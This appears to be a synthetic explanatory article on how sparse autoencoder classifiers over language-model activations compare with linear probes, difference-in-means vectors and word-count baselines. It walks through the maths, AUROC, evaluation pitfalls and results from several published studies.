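# Baselines for classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features

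## How a sparse autoencoder classifier works and what can be claimed for it

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, to predict the next word. Activations contain a lot of information about the text, such as its language, its tone and often whether the writer wants help with something dangerous. A classifier that reads them can flag harmful requests, spam or personal data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, shallow network that turns each list of activations into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. Researchers hope that each nonzero entry marks one recognisable property of the text, and they often train classifiers on the longer list instead of the original.

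A high score for an SAE classifier is hard to interpret on its own. The SAE computes its feature values from the original activations, so it cannot add information that the activations lack. At most, it puts that information into a form that is easier to use. A simpler classifier trained on the same activations, called a baseline, may do just as well or better. How much an SAE classifier's score means therefore depends on which baselines it outperforms.

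### From a text to a score

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) use Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, for several tasks, including identifying spam emails. The model splits each email into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it carries a vector $h$ of a few thousand numbers from layer to layer, and every layer reads that vector and adds its own output to it. This running sum is called the residual stream, which *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes as the communication channel between layers. The researcher copies $h$ at one chosen layer, which is layer 20 of 42 for the spam task. These copied vectors are called the raw activations.

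The SAE's encoder then computes

$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc})$$

where $W_{enc}$ is a learned matrix with one row for each hidden unit and $b_{enc}$ is a list of learned offsets. Many papers call a hidden unit a "feature". Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, prefer "latent", which keeps the unit apart from the concept it may or may not represent. Their public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 has dictionaries of about 16,000 to about a million latents, and the spam classifier uses one with 16,384.

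The function $f$ decides which latents stay on. Suppose the matrix multiplication gives four latents the values −1.4, 0.2, 0.9 and 3.1. ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps the other three. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets values below it to zero, so with thresholds of 0.5 only 0.9 and 3.1 remain, unchanged. TopK keeps the K largest values, so with K = 1 only 3.1 remains. During training, a ReLU encoder usually needs a penalty on the size of the latents to make them sparse. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, points out that this penalty also shrinks the latents that ought to be on. TopK needs no such penalty because it fixes the number of active latents directly, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) explains.

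An SAE's L0 is the average number of active latents per token. In the spam example it is 408, or about 2.5% of the dictionary. It can be far lower. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) trains a 512,000-latent SAE on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 64 latents active on each token.

A decoder turns the latents back into an approximate activation:

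$$\hat h = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}, \qquad e = h - \hat h$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction in the residual stream, and the columns together form the dictionary. The reconstruction $\hat h$ is a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of the directions whose latents are on. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines the reconstruction error $e$ as the part of the activation missing from $\hat h$. SAE training makes $e$ small while keeping $z$ sparse. It uses no labels, so nothing guarantees that the latents capture the signal for spam. Some of that signal may be in $e$, which a classifier on latents cannot use. Separate probes on $\hat h$ and $e$ can check for this.

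The autoencoder produces a list of latent values for each token, but the email has only one label. Pooling reduces the lists to one, for instance by keeping only the last token's values or by taking each latent's mean or maximum over the whole email.

The labels come in at the next step, the selection of latents. The usual rule, which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, write out in full, gives latent $i$ the value

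$$d_i = \left|\,\mu_i^{+} - \mu_i^{-}\,\right|$$

Here $\mu_i^{+}$ is the average of latent $i$'s pooled value over the spam emails in the training data, and $\mu_i^{-}$ the average over the ordinary emails. The classifier uses the $k$ latents with the largest gap between these two averages. This rule comes from work on single neurons, where *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) ranks neurons by the difference in class means.

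Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that this ranking has a weakness, because latents do not share a scale. A latent that averages 10 on spam and 8 on ordinary mail ranks above one that averages 0.5 on spam and never fires on ordinary mail, although the second may be the better detector. They report that putting latents on a common scale helps when $k$ is below about 32 and matters little above that. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead ranks latents by the mutual information between the label and whether the latent fires, ignoring how strongly it fires.

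The last step is a logistic regression, which learns a weight $w_i$ for each selected latent and a constant $c$. It computes $s = c + \sum_i w_i z_i$ and converts $s$ to a score between 0 and 1 with $1/(1+e^{-s})$. If the only active latent has the value 3.1 and the weight 1.5, and the constant is −2, then $s$ is 2.65 and the email scores 0.93.

### What AUROC measures

Most comparisons in this field use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positives correctly flagged against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the threshold for flagging changes. The area under it is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

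For example, a classifier might score two spam emails at 0.9 and 0.4, and three ordinary emails at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes six pairs of one spam and one ordinary email. The spam email at 0.9 scores higher than all three ordinary emails, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. A tie would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

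AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores would leave it at 0.83, though with a cut-off of 0.5 the classifier would then flag nothing. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing methods whose scores run on different scales, but a poor guide to how a monitor will behave in use. A system that reads millions of messages can tolerate very few false alarms, and AUROC averages over cut-offs that nobody would use in such a system. Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore also report the share of positives caught when the classifier wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

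### One latent, a selection, or all of them

The smallest SAE classifier is a single latent with a threshold. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) compute the share of a text's tokens on which a latent fires and assign the label if that share exceeds a cut-off, which they choose from values between 0.05 and 0.95. They think of an SAE as "a set of linear probes without known labels". In the encoder equation, each latent takes a weighted sum of the activation and compares it with a threshold, as a linear classifier does. The SAE supplies thousands of these classifiers, and the labelled data are used to find the one that fits the task. Gao and colleagues use a similar method to grade SAEs, fitting a one-input logistic regression to every latent for each of 61 yes-or-no tasks and keeping the best.

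Larger classifiers combine latents. The settings vary a lot from study to study, including the one by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a preliminary report from the AI company Anthropic on detecting prompts related to bioweapons:

| Study | Model | Latents in the dictionary | Latents offered to the regression | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
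| Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 16,000 to 1 million | 16 or 128 | last token in the main tests |
| Tillman and Mossing | GPT-4o | 512,000 | about 1,000 | maximum |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim | Gemma 2 9B (spam task) | 16,384 | 1,024 | four rules compared |
| Bricken and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | all | last token or maximum |

A regression on all latents usually includes a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero, so in practice fitting it also selects a subset of the latents.

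Classifiers that use more latents generally score better, so the one that is easiest to interpret rarely has the best reported score. Kantamneni and colleagues find that AUROC rises with $k$ and with the SAE's L0, while dictionary size hardly matters. In a research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues try to detect harmful intent in user prompts. They find that a single latent cannot fit even the training data and that about 20 are needed.

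### Why a few latents were expected to help

The case for SAE classifiers starts with overfitting. When the activation has several thousand coordinates and the training set only a few hundred examples, a linear classifier can almost always find a direction that separates the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Many such directions exist, and most are meaningless. A classifier restricted to 16 latents is far less able to fit arbitrary labels. If each latent also stands for a real concept, the few that separate the classes should be relevant to the task, and the classifier should keep working when the data change.

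Smith and colleagues, who initially held this view, divide what a classifier can learn into three kinds of pattern. Noise holds only in the training examples. A spurious correlation holds throughout the original data source but fails elsewhere. True signal holds everywhere. Enough data keeps a classifier from learning noise, so the main hope for SAEs was that a few meaningful latents would favour true signal over spurious correlation.

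They later came to doubt the argument, and it does have a gap, because a latent can be meaningful and still be the wrong one for the task. In an early version of their dataset, one of the best latents for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. It worked because the harmless set contained questions and the harmful set contained only instructions. A good dictionary may represent punctuation as cleanly as it represents violence, and nothing in the selection rule favors one over the other. A small $k$ limits how freely the classifier can fit the labels, but selecting the latents restores some of that freedom. With a million latents and a few dozen labelled examples, some latents will match the labels by chance.

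### Four claims that one score is made to carry

A good AUROC for an SAE classifier is often used to support several different conclusions. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against conflating such conclusions and grade the evidence for each kind of claim separately. For classifiers, four kinds of claim need to be distinguished.

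The first claim is that the classifier predicts well. A score on held-out examples from the same source supports this directly if a relevant baseline was tested on the same examples. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a correlation on the training data as weak evidence. For the strongest evidence, they ask for matched supervision and checks that no test data leaked into training.

A second claim is that the classifier works on new data. Held-out examples from the same source cannot establish this, since the question-mark latent would easily have passed such a test. The test data need to differ from the training data in a way that will occur in use, such as being in another language, or being real messages when the classifier was trained on synthetic ones.

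AUROC has almost no bearing on the claim that people can understand the classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues give an example of a latent that picks out Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, but whose automatically written description is "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone who trusted that description would misunderstand how an excellent detector works. A regression on 1,000 latents is also hard to understand, even if every latent has an accurate label. Even a classifier that people understand may rely on a property that the language model doesn't use to produce its answer.

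The last claim is that the classifier takes little enough compute to be practical. Running it can add very little compute, because the language model has to compute its activations anyway. Tillman and Mossing swap their TopK rule for JumpReLU after training, partly because JumpReLU lets them compute each latent independently, so a classifier that needs 1,000 latents can skip the remaining 511,000. But their SAE first had to be trained on 136 billion tokens of text and fine-tuned on a further 7.7 billion, which a classifier on raw activations doesn't require. One SAE can serve many classifiers, so this extra training matters less the more classifiers someone intends to build.

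These claims can appear close together, as they do in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built SAE classifiers to find personal data in text handled by the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. It reports that these classifiers carry over from synthetic to real data much better than other probes (small classifiers on activations). It also reports that probes perform about as well as language models prompted to act as judges, at a far lower cost. The first result is evidence about the SAE because it compares SAE classifiers with other probes. The second compares probes in general with prompted language models, and a probe without an SAE would provide most of the same saving.

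Each baseline removes or replaces some part of the pipeline, so beating it is evidence only for the value of that part. A linear probe on $h$ removes the encoder. A dictionary of random directions keeps the long sparse list but discards what the SAE learned, and a prompted language model replaces the reading of activations altogether. If two parts change at once, the comparison can't show which one caused the gain. For example, an SAE classifier that takes each latent's maximum over the text might score 0.95, while a linear probe on the last token scores 0.90. The gap could come from the SAE or from reading the whole text. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues recall meeting this sort of problem repeatedly. Promising results for SAEs kept appearing, then disappearing once they had worked hard enough on the baseline.

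## Linear probes on the raw activations

The simplest baseline is a linear probe, a logistic regression trained directly on $h$. It comes first because the latents contain no information that isn't already in $h$, and the probe measures how much of that information a very simple classifier can use without the SAE. If the probe and an SAE classifier both reach 0.95 on spam, the dictionary has kept the signal but wasn't needed to find it.

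An SAE classifier can still outperform a linear probe, though. Each latent has a threshold, so a weighted sum of latents is a nonlinear function of $h$ and can separate some classes that no weighted sum of the activation's coordinates can. Suppose spam comes in two kinds, advertising and phishing, and they push the activation in opposite directions from ordinary mail. One latent can fire for each kind, and a classifier that adds the two catches both. A linear probe can catch only one kind without also flagging ordinary mail. An SAE classifier may therefore do better because it is nonlinear, not because its latents are meaningful. To rule that out, a comparison should also include a few nonlinear classifiers trained on $h$.

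### Training the probe

The probe has the same form as the regression on latents, but with one weight for each coordinate of the activation, about 3,500 of them in Gemma 2 9B. Its score for text $j$ is

$$p_j = \sigma(w^\top h_j + c), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

and training looks for the $w$ and $c$ that minimise

$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[y_j\log p_j + (1-y_j)\log(1-p_j)\Big] + \frac{1}{2C}\sum_i w_i^2$$

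where $y_j$ is 1 for spam and 0 for ordinary mail. The first sum is large when the probe is confidently wrong. A spam email that scores 0.93 adds 0.07 to it, and one that scores 0.10 adds 2.30.

The last term is the L2 penalty. Without it, a probe that separates the training set perfectly could keep lowering the first sum forever by making its weights larger. Among the many directions that separate the training examples, the penalty favours those that do so with small weights. A small $C$ means a strong penalty.

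SAE classifiers are usually trained with an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, $|w_i|$, and sets most of the weights to zero. Tyagi and Heimersheim justify this choice by saying they expect only a few latents to matter for any one concept. Researchers don't generally expect this of raw coordinates, so they usually use L1 for latents and L2 for activations.

### What the two classifiers have to share

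To isolate the SAE's effect, both classifiers should read the same layer of the same model at the same tokens, and the model should receive exactly the same text, including any prompt. Tillman and Mossing found that adding a task-specific prompt before reading the activations significantly raised probe accuracy.

Published comparisons sometimes give the SAE classifier and its baseline different tokens. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that Gallifant and colleagues, who reported good results for SAE classifiers, varied how they pooled latents over the text but gave their neural baseline only the last token's hidden state. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn against attributing the whole disagreement between that work and more negative studies to pooling, since the studies also differ in their choice of latents, classifier and baseline.

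The probe and the SAE classifier should also use the same training and test examples, and every step that uses labels must use only the training data. This is easy to get wrong with SAE classifiers because they use the labels twice, once to select latents and once to fit weights. If a researcher selects 20 latents on the full training set and then splits it to tune $C$, the validation examples have already influenced the choice of latents, and the validation score will be too high. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* removes duplicate texts, including any test text that also appears in training, and then chooses $C$ from six values by five-fold cross-validation. In each round, it repeats both the selection of latents and the scaling of inputs from scratch on the four fifths of the training data used for fitting.

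The effect of the penalty depends on how the inputs are scaled. If two coordinates are equally useful but one has values ten times as large, the larger one needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the score. Its L2 penalty is then a hundredth as large, so the probe favours it. Standardising each input, by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its standard deviation, removes this effect. For the same reason, setting $C = 1$ for both classifiers does not make the comparison fair. Latents and activations have different scales and usually different penalties, so each classifier needs its own search over $C$, with a similar number of values tried.

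### The test on 113 datasets

The largest comparison of this kind is by Kantamneni and colleagues, published at the ICML machine learning conference in 2025. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels and deliberately included hard ones. Some tasks involve determining whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, or whether ChatGPT or a person wrote a passage. Others only require detecting a phrase such as "living room" in a text. Prompts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long, and any that exceeded the limit were cut at the start to keep the last token. Every dataset has at least 100 test examples, and the average is 1,945.

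Most of the experiments use Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, the layer where the baselines did best, and read only the last token. Five methods work on the raw activations:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty;
- PCA regression, which first compresses the activations to at most 100 directions along which they vary most;
- k-nearest neighbours, which labels a text by the training examples with the most similar activations;
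- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees;
- a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network with one to three hidden layers.

Each method gets ten hyperparameter settings, which for logistic regression are values of $C$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{5}$. Three of the five methods are nonlinear, in case an SAE classifier does better only because of its thresholds. The extra flexibility rarely helped, and logistic regression had the best test AUROC more often than any other method.

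The SAE probes use only logistic regression with an L1 penalty. Kantamneni and colleagues tried every available SAE at layer 20 with many values of $k$, then chose three dictionaries, with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents, using the highest-L0 version of each. They used $k = 16$ for classifiers that a person might still be able to read and $k = 128$ for performance. They admit that this preliminary search used test scores, which leaks a little information from the test set. The leak favors the SAE probes because it informed the choice of $k$ and dictionary, so it can't explain a result against them.

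### The quiver of arrows

With this many methods and datasets, some SAE probe will beat every baseline on some dataset by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore test what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. They call this test a "quiver of arrows", where the quiver is the set of available methods. For each dataset, the test works as follows.

1. Tune every baseline and record its validation AUROC, measured on labelled examples outside the test set.
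2. Pick the baseline with the highest validation AUROC and record its test AUROC.
3. Add the SAE probes to the set and pick again, still by validation AUROC.
4. Subtract the test AUROC in step 2 from the test AUROC of the new pick.

If $P$ is the set of baselines and $P'$ the same set with SAE probes added, the result is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}^{\text{test}}_{P'} - \mathrm{AUROC}^{\text{test}}_{P}$$

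Suppose logistic regression is the best baseline, with 0.91 on validation and 0.90 on the test set. An SAE probe scores 0.92 on validation and 0.89 on the test set. A practitioner who chooses by validation score would switch to the SAE probe and lose 0.01 on the test set.

The larger set of methods can do worse than the smaller one because methods are chosen by validation score. If a researcher instead took the best test score from each set, the larger set could never do worse, because it contains every method in the smaller one. Adding useless methods would then produce an apparent gain wherever one of them scored well by chance. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets when the researchers compared the best test scores. Once they chose by validation score, they could not reliably tell in advance whether the SAE or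 the baseline would do better, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably chance.

Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the test is itself biased. Three dictionaries and two values of $k$ make six SAE probes, and each adds another chance of selecting a probe that overfits, scoring well on validation but poorly on the test set. To check whether this explains their findings, they compared the best SAE probe with the best baseline directly on test AUROC, and the SAE probes still did worse.

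### Results with plentiful data

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUROC fell slightly. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the pick was the same with and without SAE probes on the other 99 tasks, and those zero differences keep the average small. But the drop does show that the 14 switches lowered test AUROC overall, even though validation scores favoured every one of them.

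Kantamneni and colleagues also find that an SAE probe beats the baseline on 2.2% of datasets when both read only the last token. They describe the sample as 60 random datasets but list scores for 46, and 2.2% of 46 is one dataset. On that dataset, which contains true-or-false commonsense questions, the SAE probe scores 0.708 and logistic regression 0.695.

The win rate exaggerates how far the SAE probes trail logistic regression. Logistic regression scores at least 0.99 on 21 of those 46 datasets, which leaves almost no room to beat it. Its lead over the SAE probe with an L0 of 408 averages about 0.015 across all 46. The gap tends to be wider on harder tasks. For deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, logistic regression scores 0.891 and the SAE probe 0.823. Using the whole text as input to the SAE classifier changes the win rate considerably, but the baseline should then use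 the whole text too.

This is unsurprising when data are plentiful, because the SAE discards some of the activation and a dense probe with enough examples can find the right direction by itself. Bricken and colleagues found SAE classifiers slightly ahead, but they used only one dataset, and Kantamneni and colleagues suggest it may belong to the small minority on which SAE probes outperform dense probes.

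### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

If classifiers that use a few meaningful latents resist overfitting, they should have an advantage when the training data are poor. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with three kinds of poor training data.

| Condition | Settings | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 20 training-set sizes from 2 to 1,024 | quiver of arrows |
| Class imbalance | 19 shares of positive examples from 5% to 95%, with the same share in the test set | quiver of arrows |
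| Label noise | 11 shares of flipped training labels from 0 to 50%, with a clean test set | logistic regression against one SAE probe |

SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting in any of the three.

The result for scarce data is stronger than it may look, because validation is nearly useless with so few examples. With more than 128 examples, the researchers set aside a fifth for validation. With 13 to 128 they use six-fold cross-validation, with 4 to 12 they hold out two examples at a time, and with two or three they have to tune on the training examples themselves. With the fewest examples, most methods get a perfect validation score, and the researchers break these ties in favour of SAE probes. In effect, the experiment tests a policy of using an SAE probe by default whenever there are too few examples to choose a method by validation. If sparse latents were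 a good safeguard against overfitting, this policy should have improved results, but on average it didn't.

Under class imbalance, the procedure tended to pick SAE probes at the more extreme ratios, again without improving test AUROC. Across these conditions, it picked them for as many as 40 datasets at some settings, so the averages did not stay flat simply because SAE probes were never picked.

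Label noise needs a different design because flipped labels also corrupt the validation set. The researchers assume that a practitioner would use the methods that had worked best in other settings, so they compare logistic regression with the SAE probe that has 16,000 latents and $k = 128$. The SAE probe had the higher test AUROC on many datasets and noise levels, but it performed poorly as the noise increased. This is the opposite of what the overfitting argument predicts, possibly because flipped labels can cause errors both in selecting the latents and in training the classifier on them.

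The researchers repeated these experiments on Llama 3.1 8B at layer 16. A few datasets favoured SAE probes more clearly than any had on Gemma, but SAE probes showed no significant advantage with plentiful data and no improvement in the other three conditions. This replication is a weaker test of SAEs than the main experiments because it uses a single SAE with an L0 of only 55, and AUROC rose with L0 on Gemma.

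### The fixed-layer objection

All the Gemma results come from one layer, and a reader of the *Takeaways* post objected that this is unfair to SAE probes. A model might represent a concept with a handful of latents at layer 12 but only as a faint mixture of other things at layer 20. A probe restricted to 16 or even 128 latents would then have little information to use. A dense probe can add up thousands of weak signals, and a nonlinear one can combine them in more complicated ways. Using the wrong layer therefore hurts both types of classifier, but it hurts the sparse one more. Layer 20 was also picked because the baselines did best there, which adds to the worry.

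The reader proposed putting every method into the quiver at a range of layers. A commenter on the post agreed that a fixed layer favours dense probes somewhat, but doubted that changing it would matter much. Neither had run the experiment. Trying every method at ten layers would also give ten times as many chances to win on validation by luck, which matters most when data are scarce.

The same reader also argued that even a perfect SAE, with no reconstruction error and a clear meaning for every latent, might do badly in this evaluation for two reasons. Some properties, such as whether one sentence follows from another, may have no simple linear representation at any layer. Other properties may be made up of many small features, more than $k$ allows. The data give some support to the second reason, since AUROC keeps rising as $k$ grows on almost every dataset, in most cases fairly smoothly.

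These two points explain why a sparse classifier might lose, but they don't make the comparison unfair in the way a badly chosen layer would, because someone who wants to detect a property still gets a worse detector. They do limit what we can conclude about SAEs in general. Researchers also use SAEs to discover features that nobody has labelled, and a loss on labelled tasks is much weaker evidence about that use. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that a basis of "true" model representations might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probing. They suggest settling the question with toy models whose true features are known.

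### Synthetic features and other recent tests

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) partly addresses this by generating artificial activations from features that its designers specify, so the correct answer for every example is known. Logistic regression on the activations detects when each feature is on with a mean F1 of 0.974, where F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of positives detected. The best SAE architecture reaches about 0.88. Poor labels or missing concepts can't explain this gap, because the data contain every feature by construction. The SAEs failed to recover some of the features well. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, which were trained on labels for each feature and had a threshold tuned for each one. It also doesn't test how a classifier would do with a perfect dictionary.

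Even a single coordinate of the raw activations, a cruder baseline than a linear probe, can outperform a single SAE latent. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) uses 600 labelled texts to pick the best latent or input coordinate for each class, then measures AUROC on 1,200 others. The raw coordinates beat the average score of the paper's trained SAEs in all 18 settings, by 0.0002 to 0.18. Each SAE had 1,024 latents to choose from, while the number of raw coordinates was different. Even so, if a trained SAE's latents correspond to the labelled concepts, it should contain better single detectors than its input does.

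*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) ran a similar test on real language models, using eight text-classification datasets. In one comparison, SAE latents and raw activations both scored 92.21%. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE was about one percentage point behind. The paper also tested a method that keeps a learned dictionary but replaces the SAE's one-step encoder with an iterative search for the best sparse code for each activation. This method beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the raw probe on six, but its average lead over the raw probe was only 0.2 points. The encoder may therefore cause part of the SAE classifiers' shortfall, and sparse codes themselves may be roughly as good as raw activations.

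### One to ten positive examples

Kantamneni and colleagues never go below 5% positives in their imbalance tests. A monitor for rare misbehaviour could face a much smaller share, with three harmful examples among thousands of harmless ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim study this case. They posted the current version of their paper in October 2026, and *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2025) is an earlier workshop version.

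The first task uses as few as one spam email and 1,750 ordinary ones for training. The second uses Llama 3.3 70B and MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict its beliefs. Its negatives are 340 honest examples. Each result is an average over ten random shuffles of the data, and the test sets are balanced.

Tyagi and Heimersheim's main finding is that using all the negatives, rather than only as many as there are positives, helps most when positives are scarce. With one to ten positives, it raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty, and the share of positives caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 0.093 and 0.034. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gains were only 0.000 and 0.007. These averages cover the five probes with the highest AUROC, whatever their type. The study plots SAE and linear probes as separate curves but gives no average figure for how much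 the SAE adds.

It does report one difference between SAE probes and linear probes. When GPT-4o mini wrote extra spam emails based on the few real ones, SAE probes kept improving even at 10 or 20 times the original number of positives, while linear probes improved moderately and then levelled off. Perhaps SAE probes are less able to fit the style of the generated emails, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, and it covers only the spam task.

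Selecting latents is also unreliable with so few positives. With a single spam email, $\mu_i^{+}$ in the selection rule is that email's value for latent $i$, so the ranking favours whatever the email contains. If the email is about cheap watches, the rule would select latents for watches and could discard latents for more general signs of spam. The linear probe can overfit to watches too, but it has no selection step that could discard those signs.

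The main results use $C = 1$ for both classifiers, because holding out one of three positives for validation would leave only two for training. This is realistic, but a gap between the curves could then come from the penalty as much as from the SAE. Tyagi and Heimersheim also tune $C$ in a supplementary experiment, using a separate balanced set of labelled examples. This makes the comparison fairer, but it assumes extra positives that someone with only three would not have.

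## Difference-in-means vectors and word-count classifiers

A difference-in-means vector is the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones. Unlike a linear probe, it needs no optimiser and has no penalty to tune. It is the natural baseline for a single latent, since both score a text along one direction in the residual stream. The difference-in-means direction is computed from the labelled examples, whereas the latent's direction comes from SAE training and labels at most help to pick it out of the dictionary. A word-count classifier is even cruder and doesn't use the language model.

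### One direction from two averages

For spam detection, let $\mu^+$ be the average activation of the spam emails and $\mu^-$ the average activation of the ordinary ones. The direction $\theta$ and the score of a new email with activation $h$ are

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad s(h) = \theta^\top h$$

Difference-in-means weights every coordinate by the gap between the class means. The usual rule for selecting latents also computes this gap for each latent, but it keeps only the latents with the largest gaps and then fits new weights.

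A second version corrects for how activations vary within each class:

$$s_{\text{white}}(h) = \theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} h$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how coordinates vary, individually and in pairs, among emails of the same class. Multiplying by its inverse, called whitening, reduces the weight on directions in which emails differ for reasons unrelated to spam. The result is linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method much older than language models. Tyagi and Heimersheim credit the use of both versions as probes to Marks and Tegmark, who call the version without whitening a mass-mean probe.

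### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. Spam averages (1, 0) and ordinary mail averages (−1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For any scoring direction $w$, the AUROC is then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top \theta}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top \Sigma\, w}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. The numerator is the gap between the two average scores. The denominator is the standard deviation of the difference between a random spam score and a random ordinary score.

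| Direction | Gap between average scores | Standard deviation within a class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means, (1, 0) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Whitened, (1, −0.8) | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| An unthresholded latent, (0.9, 0.436) | 1.80 | 1.28 | 0.84 |

The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so difference-in-means gives it zero weight. But it shares most of its random variation with the first coordinate, so subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first cancels much of that variation and leaves the gap between the classes unchanged. The latent instead adds some of the second coordinate, which makes the scores noisier.

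The latent has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the difference-in-means direction. Another latent, along (0.9, −0.436), has the same similarity but an AUROC of 0.98, so similarity to the difference-in-means vector is a poor measure of how well a latent detects something. A latent can also beat difference-in-means because it happens to lean towards the whitened direction, in which case a linear probe could have found an equally good direction without a dictionary. Beating only difference-in-means is therefore weak evidence that the SAE contributed anything.

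Real latents also have thresholds below which they output zero. If the threshold for the latent along (0.9, 0.436) is at the midpoint between the classes, all the emails that score below it tie, and the latent's AUROC drops from 0.84 to about 0.80.

### When to whiten

If both classes are normal with the same covariance, no classifier can rank examples better than the whitened direction. But $\Sigma$ is hard to estimate. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has about 3,500 coordinates, so $\Sigma$ has more than six million distinct entries, and an estimate from 144 texts has no inverse. The standard remedy is to blend the estimate with the identity matrix. Putting all the weight on the identity matrix gives plain difference-in-means. Unlabelled emails from the same source can also help, because using the covariance of all emails instead of the within-class covariance changes only the length of the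 whitened direction.

Plain difference-in-means is therefore the better choice when labelled examples are few, or when activations vary by about the same amount in every direction. Whitening helps when some correlations are strong and there is enough data to estimate them. Standardising each coordinate separately cannot replace whitening, because it leaves the correlations in place. In the two-dimensional example, both variances are already 1, so standardising would change nothing.

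With a very strong L2 penalty, a linear probe's weights become proportional to the difference in means, but with a weak penalty and plenty of normally distributed data, they approach the whitened direction. If difference-in-means and a well-tuned probe get the same score, either there was little correlated noise to remove or the training set was too small to estimate it.

Both versions fail when the positives include two opposing kinds, like the advertising and phishing emails that a linear probe could not catch together. If the two kinds are equally common, their average can match the average of ordinary mail, which leaves $\theta$ close to zero.

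Tyagi and Heimersheim left both mass-mean probes and linear discriminant analysis for future work, so their few-example experiments don't show which version to use. They tested a related score, which is the activation's cosine similarity to the average positive example minus its similarity to the average negative example.

### The AxBench detection test

The main comparison of difference-in-means vectors with single latents is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). This benchmark tests concept detection in text and steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it writes about a chosen concept. Its 500 concepts are automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, such as "references to debugging processes and tools". This should favour the SAE, because every concept comes with a latent that is supposed to represent it.

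Each concept has 72 positive and 72 negative training texts. GPT-4o-mini generated the positives, and Gemma generated the ordinary negatives. The test also includes hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense. For a concept about mathematical roots, a hard negative might be about tree roots.

Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* gives the AUROC for two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Gemma 2 9B:

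| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| Bag-of-words | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| SAE latent chosen by description | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |
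| PCA | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.622 | 0.652 |

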